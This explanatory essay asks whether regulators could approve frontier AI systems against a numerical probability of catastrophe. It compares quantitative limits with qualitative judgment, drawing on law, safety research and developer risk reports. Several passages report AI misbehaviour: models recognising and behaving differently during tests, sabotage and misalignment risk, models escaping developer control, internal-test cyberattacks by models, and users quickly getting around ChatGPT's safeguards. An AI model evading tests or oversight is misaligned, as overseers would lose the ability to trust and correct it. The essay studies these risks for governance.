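# Whether states could agree on a probability of AI catastrophe they cannot measure

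## What it would mean to approve AI by its probability of catastrophe

The companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, make a few decisions with large consequences, chiefly whether to start a big training run and whether to release the result. States could govern these decisions by giving an international body the power to approve each system first, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft designs. No such body exists. If states created one, they would need an approval criterion, the condition a developer must meet before it may train or release a system. An obvious criterion would be that the chance of catastrophe stays below a stated number, for example one in a million per year.

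The trouble is that nobody can measure that chance. Experts have estimated it, and their estimates differ by factors of hundreds.

"Catastrophe" here means an event that causes more than a stated level of harm. People who write about AI risk set that level anywhere from about fifty deaths to human extinction, so a probability of catastrophe means little without a definition and a time span.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

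A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given harm. Older industries use them routinely, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries that use two limits in this way, an operator whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

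A capability threshold is a limit defined by what an AI system can do in tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents several leading developers, gives the example in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) of a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Evaluators can give a system that kind of task and score its answers, and a second team can repeat the test. Mainly for this reason, capability thresholds have become the most common kind of threshold in the safety policies that developers publish.

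They are only a loose stand-in for risk, though. Whether dangerous instructions lead to deaths also depends on how many people want to use them, how competent those people are, who can reach the system and how well society has prepared. Two systems with the same test score can carry quite different risks if one is available only through a monitored service and the other can be downloaded by anyone. A risk threshold is attractive because it would take all of these factors into account, but someone would have to estimate them.

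### What the number would have to specify

"The probability of catastrophe must stay below one in a million" is still too vague to apply as a rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a system. To meet that standard, the rule's drafters would have to settle at least five things.

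A limit on the probability of catastrophe has to specify the harm it covers, because the same number could be lax for extinction and impossibly strict for an event that kills fifty people. Regulators in other fields often set a series of limits, so that the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises.

The time span matters as much. A risk of one in a million per year, if it stays constant, comes to about 75 in a million over 75 years. Aviation regulators count risk per flight hour and nuclear regulators count it per plant-year, and the period of risk ends when the aircraft lands or the plant closes. AI has no equally natural unit. A developer that publishes a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) cannot take them back, so the period of risk has no clear end.

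The authority would also have to decide whether the limit covers one system or all AI. Suppose it approves 200 systems, each with a risk of exactly one in a million per year. If the risks are separate, they add up to about one in 5,000 per year, which the public might find much less reassuring than the figure in the rule. Many expert estimates cover all AI up to some distant date, so the authority could not compare them with a limit for a single system without first deciding how much of the total risk that system contributes.

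The drafters must also choose between absolute and marginal risk. Marginal risk is the amount by which one system raises the probability of a harm above what it would be without that system. Koessler and her colleagues use a marginal limit as their opening illustration: the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage with an AI system must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Such a limit avoids blaming a developer for crimes that would have happened anyway, but it needs a baseline, which is getting harder to establish. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and warned that data on attacks carried out without frontier AI will become scarcer as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal operations. Another weakness of a purely marginal rule is that a long series of systems could each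 add a little risk and still pass.

Finally, the rule must state how confident the estimate has to be. Suppose an assessor thinks it 90% likely that the yearly risk from a system is one in ten million, and 10% likely that it is one in ten thousand. If the limit is one in a million, the system passes on the more likely figure. It fails on the probability-weighted average, which is about one in 100,000, or ten times the limit. It also fails if the rule requires 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, because the assessor is only 90% confident of that. Whether the system passes therefore depends on how the rule treats uncertainty, and a rule that doesn't specify this leaves the result undecided.

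### Why nobody can measure it

This kind of doubt differs from the uncertainty in a game of dice. A player rolling a fair die knows that each face has a one in six chance but still cannot predict the next roll. This is chance variation, and no amount of study removes it. If the die may be loaded and the player doesn't know how, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Rolling the die a few hundred times would remove most of that uncertainty.

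With AI catastrophe, the second kind of uncertainty dominates, and there are no repeated trials to learn from. Jackson and colleagues describe disagreement about which sequences of events could lead to disaster, as well as about how probable each step is.

A probability can be a frequency calculated from past cases or a degree of belief. An insurer who puts a driver's chance of a crash this year at 4% gets the figure from a record of many similar drivers, and a rival insurer with the same record can check it. A historian who puts the chance of a particular war at 4% is expressing a degree of belief. That belief may be well or badly reasoned, and someone who makes many such estimates can build up a record of accuracy, but there is no set of past cases from which to calculate the right answer. A probability of AI catastrophe is also a degree of belief, and an approval criterion that used it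 would treat it as a frequency that others could check.

How far any record is from supplying the number can be worked out with a statistical shortcut known as the rule of three. Suppose a failure has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians ask at what value that chance drops to 5%:

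(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

No one can run a series of trials to measure the probability of a catastrophe. Each trial would put the world at risk, and the first failure might kill the experimenters and end the trials.

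A clean record for earlier AI systems is weak evidence that a new one is safe. A developer might point out that people have already held billions of conversations with AI systems and that none has ended in catastrophe. But by the rule of three, a billion conversations without a catastrophe only put the upper bound at three catastrophes per billion, and at that rate the next billion would bring three on average. A developer who cites this record also assumes that the trials are alike, when the authority would be judging a new system with abilities that its predecessors lacked.

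### How aviation does it

Aviation regulators apply a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but flight records alone cannot show that a new design meets it. By the rule of three, that would take about three billion flight hours without a single such failure, and no manufacturer flies a new design for that long before carrying passengers.

Engineers instead calculate an aircraft's failure rate from those of its parts, which they find from tests and service. If an aircraft has three hydraulic circuits, each of which fails once in a thousand hours, and the failures are independent, then all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Real circuits can share a cause of failure, and engineers spend much of their effort finding such causes. Decades of flights and accident investigations then show where the calculation was wrong. The Frontier Model Forum attributes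 the success of aviation's limits to this combination of empirical data and well-understood failure modes, and points out that frontier AI lacks the historical data and may fail in unprecedented ways. Jackson and colleagues add that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a machine can fail, but nobody can list every way a general-purpose system might fail, because it works in open-ended settings.

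Not everyone accepts that this rules the method out. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought nuclear and aviation representatives together with AI developers. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants objected that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The objection has some merit. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of catastrophic reactor failures without a long record of meltdowns, by splitting them into smaller events. But its analysts could observe individual failures of pumps, valves and operators. It is much less clear what the equivalent parts of an AI catastrophe would be, or whether anyone has observed them failing.

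### What the rules ask for in 2026

Lawmakers have so far written rules that do not use a probability of catastrophe. The most detailed is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, but the Act is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

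The Code does require signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. They may do so in words, and one of the Code's examples of an acceptable estimate pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories use tiers that they must define by what the model can do. They may add risk estimates to the tiers, but the procedure sets no maximum probability. They must also leave a safety margin for error, including the possibility that their tests missed some of what the model can do.

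CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that providers, not the Commission, choose the acceptable level of risk. They have to set it in advance, so they cannot quietly relax it when a release date approaches. Martino Lena (2026) complains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Commission's AI Office is still enforcing the Act using definitions that come partly from the companies.

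California's law defines the harm more precisely but leaves its likelihood just as open. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The law does not give a numerical probability for "material". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must publish summaries of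 their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, but they do not need anyone's approval to release it.

The closest thing states have to a common text is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted that May. They planned to identify thresholds at which the level of risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They described severe risk largely by capability, such as meaningfully helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon, or evading human oversight, and they named no probability. At the same summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and their commitments expressly allowed them to use either capabilities or estimates of risk. An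 authority that wanted a numerical limit would have no existing legal figure to adopt.

### How far apart the estimates are

Approval would have to start from judgment, and well-informed people can disagree widely. Suppose one group of them puts the probability that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 0.1%, and another puts it at 25%. The second estimate is 250 times the first, and forecasting studies have found gaps of about this size. Spread evenly over 75 years, the lower estimate is about 13 in a million per year and the higher about 3,800 in a million. If states capped the risk from all AI at one in a thousand per year, the first group would judge the risk to be well within the limit, and the second would judge it to be nearly four times the limit.

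Waiting would take too long to settle the matter. By the rule of three, it would take close to 800 years without a catastrophe to rule out the higher rate, even if AI systems became no more dangerous over that time.

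## The case for putting a number in the rule

People who want a numerical limit know that the estimates vary widely. They argue that an authority has to decide how much risk is too much, so it should decide openly and in advance. The main advocates are SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and a group of researchers who proposed in 2024 that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Their critics think the estimates are too unreliable to use in a rule.

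### Two questions in one decision

Whether to approve a system depends on how much risk it carries and how much risk people will accept. Specialists can study the first question, but the second is political. Suppose two members of an authority vote against the same system. One thinks the yearly risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand and would accept one in ten thousand. The other thinks the risk is one in a million but would accept no more than one in a billion. The second member thinks the system is safer but still objects, because they tolerate far less risk. If the two argue only about test results, they will miss this difference. A limit in the rule would make them first settle how much risk to accept.

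*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's main statement of the case, says that regulators should set the tolerable level of risk through democratically legitimate processes. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, chose aviation's limit, but AI developers set their own tolerance through the safeguards they pick, and outsiders can rarely tell what it is. Russell warns more bluntly that the companies are gambling with human survival (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

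A numerical limit is attractive for an international body because two governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could still sign it. But a government that wants its companies' systems approved could accept a strict limit and then press for low risk estimates, and the political argument would continue in technical language.

### A common scale

A probability also lets an authority compare the risk of an AI system helping someone make a pathogen with the risk of one escaping human control, or compare either with the risk from a nuclear plant. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI argues that using probabilities would allow proper comparisons of risk and benefit across industries. It also expects regulators to find it easier to set a risk tolerance than a list of capability thresholds and matching safeguards, because the technology changes fast.

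*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* collects limits from other fields, which show how strict a comparable limit for AI would be. The strictest American structural target for hospitals and emergency facilities is one failure in ten million per year. A US rocket launch may expose the most endangered member of the public to a risk of no more than one in a million. Even the loosest limits it collects concern harms much smaller than human extinction.

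Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, compared the risk from AI with the risks other industries accept in an October 2026 interview with a Chinese news outlet, which 张 (2026) republished as *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*. He quoted a 20% risk from AI, which he attributed to founders of the field such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He said that aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear technology accept risks far below 1%, in some cases as low as 0.001%.

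Comparing the two risks requires a common time span. Miailhe, in *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen*, cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years. A 20% risk over thirty years is about 0.7% per year. If the 0.001% is also a yearly figure, which Miailhe does not say, Hinton's upper estimate is about 700 times higher, rather than 20,000 times, as the raw percentages suggest. The gap is still very large for anyone who takes Hinton's estimate seriously.

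### Who has to prove what

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum that developers should have to show rigorously that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He did not yet propose a number. He asked for proof that a system would not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers, and admitted that "safe" was too vague as a requirement.

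A numerical limit would establish what the developer has to prove and what happens when the risk is unknown. A developer that cannot say whether its system's yearly risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion has not shown that it meets a limit of one in a million, so the system would not be approved yet. If the authority had to prove danger instead, the same uncertainty would allow the system to go ahead. Because so little is known about AI catastrophe, the burden of proof could decide more cases than the exact figure.

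### The number behind a decision without numbers

SaferAI's most distinctive argument is that authorities and companies already use a number, whether or not they know it. Its essay describes a conversation its staff say they have had many times. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak because an attack that could kill more than a million people is quite likely to get past them. The other puts the chance at about 5%. Asked whether 5% is acceptable, the second person says yes, because it would be hard to get much lower and holding back would be at least as risky. Their apparent disagreement about safeguards was really about whether a 5% chance is acceptable, which capability tests alone could not have settled.

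This argument shows a little less than SaferAI claims. Someone who approves a system reveals only that the risk seemed tolerable, and a committee may approve one without agreeing on an estimate of the risk. But the argument does expose a problem, because an authority that works without numbers could accept a 5% risk in one case and refuse a 0.5% risk in the next, and neither its members nor the applicants could tell.

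Sometimes a developer is already close to stating a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company no credit for risk tolerance, although the company already assigned scores to its risks and had only to say which score was too high.

Campos and colleagues explain how a stated tolerance would govern daily decisions. The developer starts with a limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage. It then builds a risk model, which sets out the steps from the system's abilities to the harm and gives a number for each. The developer uses the limit and the model to work out pairs of measurable conditions: if the system reaches a certain score on a test, the safeguards must reach a certain strength.

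In the paper's fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must protect the model to a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage from cyberattacks below 1% per year. If the developer cannot reach that level, it must pause development until it can. To set the threshold score, the developer might survey experts on which task a model would have to master to raise a crime group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points.

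Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would also use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but would base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. SaferAI treats the risk tolerance itself as a binding limit on the estimated risk after safeguards.

Campos and colleagues concede that current methods struggle to establish links between test scores and harm. In its essay, SaferAI responds by citing nuclear power, where the first risk estimates were poor. Because analysts had to publish their methods, outsiders could criticise them, and both the estimates and the reactors improved. This precedent supports asking for estimates early, but gives less support for basing approvals on them before there are failure records to correct them.

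### Russell's limit

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell proposes limiting the risk of extinction to between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. He starts from a tolerable risk of nuclear meltdown, which he puts at one in ten million per year, and goes lower because extinction would be far worse.

He reached about the same figure by a different argument in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar events, and that humanity would accept something close to one in 100 million per year. But he said that the actual risk was very hard to quantify, partly because nobody understands how the systems work, and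 that he did not know where the widely quoted estimates came from. Russell can defend a limit without estimating the actual risk if developers bear the burden of proving that they meet it.

Russell's derivation from nuclear power is loose. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists an American guideline for reactor core damage of one in 10,000 per year. Russia and France apply the figure of one in ten million to large releases of radioactive material. If Russell had started from the American figure and tightened it by the same factor, he would have arrived at a figure between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

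Other reasoning leads to a much stricter limit. Suppose a meltdown would kill 8,000 people and its probability is limited to one in ten million per year. Extinction would kill about a million times as many, so a rule that held expected deaths constant would limit its probability to one in ten trillion per year. States would have to bargain over the figure because no calculation determines it.

Russell concludes that current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Hinton's range of 10–20% risk over thirty years is consistent with that, since it comes to between 0.35% and 0.74% per year, or roughly 350,000 to 740,000 times a limit of one in 100 million per year.

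### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might show that it meets a limit. Its co-authors include Russell, Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The paper argues that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot establish its absence. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

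Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable and how probable the unacceptable ones are allowed to be, ideally after collective deliberation. A *verifier* then produces a result anyone can check, either a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model would cover the lines, generators and electricity demand. The specification might cap the yearly probability of a large blackout, and the verifier would check the system against both.

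The proof holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate. Engineers can model a power grid fairly well, but a world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to cover what millions of users might do with its answers.

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In 2024, under David Dalrymple, it set out to build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that checks the AI's behaviour against mathematical guarantees. The programme has since changed course, and Ammann took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she judges timely international consensus on such a workflow less likely than before.

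ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools. According to *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA had hoped that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, but says the pace of progress has disproved that hypothesis.

AI agents have made proofs much easier to produce, and the programme now aims to use them to verify software and hardware at scale. Ammann points out that assurance then depends more on the specifications and assumptions behind each proof, which people still have to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes methods for bounding the probability of harmful behaviour by frontier systems themselves as neither common nor currently practical.

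*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case of compliant behaviour once the cases become complex enough. This is a limited problem for the proposal, because an authority only needs to avoid certifying unsafe systems, not to certify every safe one. But some developers with safe systems would never be able to prove them safe.

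### What each kind of limit asks of the estimator

A limit on each system looks simplest because the estimator can study one product at a time, but harm often depends on several systems together. If an attacker plans with one system and writes malicious code with another, the estimator has to decide how much of the damage to attribute to each.

A yearly limit on the risk from all AI is closer to what the public cares about. Campos and colleagues describe a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among different abilities, and an authority could divide a budget for the whole industry in the same way. If it allowed a total risk of one in 100 million per year and shared this equally among 200 systems, each would get one in 20 billion. The estimator would need a figure for every system in use, including those that developers can no longer withdraw. The authority would also need a rule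 for dividing the budget, and states would have strong reasons to fight over the shares.

A limit on marginal risk also requires an estimate of the baseline risk. The revised ARIA plan gives a version of this, an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Comparing the two risks is sometimes easier than estimating either one. An assessor may have good evidence that a system doubles an attacker's chance of disabling a power grid without knowing how many people want to try. But if the rule limits the increase in percentage points, the assessor needs that number too.

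An upper confidence bound requires the developer to show, with a stated confidence, that the risk is no higher than the limit. The developer doesn't have to estimate the most likely value, and can make pessimistic assumptions wherever it lacks knowledge. This form best fits the argument about the burden of proof, but it is also the most demanding, because the bound fails if the analysis leaves out an important route to disaster. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer has missed one, and that the yearly risk in that case is one in a thousand. That possibility alone adds one in 100,000 to the yearly risk, a thousand times Russell's limit, however small the risks that the developer did analyse.

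### A ban in practice

In a debate with Tegmark published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that a developer cannot prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask for specific facts about a plane's parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, but a general-purpose AI system has no obvious equivalent. He thought a ban on superintelligence would in practice ban the model two generations ahead. Researchers also have to build at least parts of an advanced system to learn whether it is safe, and under a ban only a licensed monopoly could do so.

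Russell's limit would be as restrictive as Ball fears, even by Ball's estimate of the risk. Ball gave 0.01% when asked in the debate for his probability of doom, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Spread over 75 years, 0.01% is a little over one in a million per year, more than a hundred times Russell's limit of one in 100 million.

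Several advocates accept that a company that cannot make its case would not be allowed to proceed. Tegmark would reject its application and tell it to come back when it can. He compares this with American nuclear regulation. As he describes it, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it starts building, but may choose any design that achieves this. He expects controllable tools, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold, to continue under ordinary rules. He thinks society would lose little by waiting twenty years for superintelligence.

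AI companies have told Russell that regulators cannot impose any requirement on risk because the companies do not know how to comply with one, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). He replies that nobody would accept this from the builders of nuclear power stations. He also imagines an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating people, and the industry cannot guarantee anything because it does not know how they work. On this view, the fault may lie in training huge models that nobody understands, and developers may have to find another way to build AI.

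The reply is consistent, but it means the exact number makes little difference for now. If no developer can establish any useful bound, limits of one in a million and one in a billion lead to the same refusals. The figure would matter later, as the condition for lifting the ban, and in the meantime it would give developers a reason to work on systems they can analyse. Ball's point about learning by building is strongest here, since a ban that also stopped experiments would slow the research needed to lift it.

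Developers might also produce the required number even if they cannot measure the risk. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* favours great caution but opposes regulation that asks for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". A company with billions of dollars depending on approval would have a strong incentive to supply such numbers, and an authority that could not tell a sound estimate from an invented one would approve the system.

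## The case for qualitative judgment instead of a number

Even people under no commercial pressure might invent a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that every published probability of human extinction from AI is a guess, however sincere the forecaster, and that governments should not build rules on guesses. They don't object in principle to giving odds on one-off events, and they think companies may find such forecasts helpful, but they object to states relying on them.

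A government that restricts people because of a probability has to be able to explain the figure to them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. The people and companies that stood to benefit from those models would lose out, and they could fairly ask how the government arrived at the number.

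### Past cases, theory and opinion

Forecasters usually base a probability on a record of past cases. Car insurers have such a record, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which set of drivers they use, which is good enough for their business. For AI, forecasters have looked at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the uncertainty is about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that none of these cases helps anyone judge that.

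With a good theory, people can estimate the probability of an event nobody has observed. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Combining the two gives a defensible probability of such a catastrophe. The closest equivalent for AI is estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI, which assume that such a system must perform about as many operations as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, the estimates don't show whether people would stay in control.

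The remaining basis for an estimate is opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate records on short-range questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons, they found few quantitative models and the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They think averaging the answers would not help much, because the forecasters may share a bias.

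A forecaster could decline to explain and point to a good record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how many forecasts it would take for a record to reveal that someone exaggerates small risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they judge, but one never reports a probability below a floor, ε. They judge separate sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard measure of accuracy, the gap between their average scores is of the order of ε², while a single score has a variance of about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart therefore grows as 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million for a floor of 1%.

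They go too far in concluding that nobody could detect the exaggeration. The number is so large because the forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about fairly common events. A test using only rare events would reveal the exaggeration much sooner. Someone who gives 1% to each of a thousand unrelated events expects about ten of them to happen, but if the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. Such a test could not show that skill with other rare events carries over to AI, though, so their doubt about that stands.

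The argument is also stronger for extinction than for smaller disasters. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, and there are past terrorist attacks and disease outbreaks on that scale. AI may change how often they happen, but an analyst would still have past cases to start from.

### If nobody knows the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also accept governments using forecasts of AI's measurable abilities or its economic effects. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommended resilience (measures that limit damage and speed up recovery) over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few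 hands.

Several readers who commented under the 2024 essay asked how the authors know that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. One accepted that policies should be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, and asked why they should not also have to be worthwhile if the risk is high.

In a note, Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict freedom. Russell puts the burden on developers, so he reaches the opposite conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. The unreliable estimate does not by itself support either position.

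Where Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of justification is easiest to defend when a restriction protects people from the consequences of their own decisions. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who had no say in the system's release. Those people could reasonably reject the belief that the system was safe and ask the government to explain why it allowed the release.

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, posted a different reply, arguing that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, but in words that others interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor use one such word, "negligible". On 28 January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", which could mean almost any probability. Metaculus forecasters put the probability of an invasion at 45% that day.

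The product manager also argued that numbers show how one belief bears on another. Suppose a sceptic puts AI catastrophe at about one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, while the worried person sees an 80% chance. If the attack happens, the sceptic should change their mind a lot and the worried person hardly at all. In the post, the sceptic's figure for catastrophe rises to one in a thousand, but it can consistently rise only to one in 10,000. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe after it is already ten in a million, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The mistake rather helps the product manager's case, since nobody could have caught it if the post had said "unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely".

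The complaint about legitimacy remains, because a number can be useful in an argument among analysts without being a good enough reason to refuse a company permission. The product manager seems to accept something close to this, saying that the exact spread of the estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying the events that might lead to catastrophe.

### What judgment looks like in practice

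An authority that abandoned numbers would still need a procedure. AI companies have begun to develop one. A developer names the harms it is worried about and writes a structured argument that the risk of each is acceptable. Reviewers then give a verdict in words.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of qualitative judgment, written as practice for obligations the company might later place on itself. It considers whether Anthropic's models might take harmful actions on their own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rates the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". It was published with an internal review and an outside one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR reports that Anthropic meant the models "do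 not pose a significant risk" of contributing significantly to catastrophe, but "significant" is also undefined.

The method has since become more detailed. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument about misalignment has eight main claims, most of them graded in words. Anthropic says, for example, that its models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that the expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is "low". It lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic also had Claude, its own AI, review the assessment, and the report includes that review.

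This format is useful to an authority because a reviewer can object to a particular claim and the developer can respond with evidence on that point. Given only a figure of one in 10,000, the reviewer would not know what to challenge.

Combining graded claims is harder. Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour across the board and that staff have not noticed. Four claims support that grade, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and that each figure is the probability a person who began at even odds would assign after seeing one line of evidence. Together, the four lines would lower the probability to about 3% if they are independent, but only to around 20% if they all reflect the same observation. A reader can't tell from the grades alone which figure is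 closer to the truth.

### Two parties, one word

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked Anthropic's misalignment argument on METR's behalf that October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, and the reviewers' best guess was that this was correct. The company and an outside critic thus appeared to agree.

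The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

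The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

The two sides may have had similar probabilities in mind when they used the word "low", but the word alone cannot establish that. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the rating to "low" because of recent security incidents, in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Yet the company also said that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". If Anthropic could have chosen either grade on its own scale, an outside reviewer who accepts one of them has not agreed to anything very exact.

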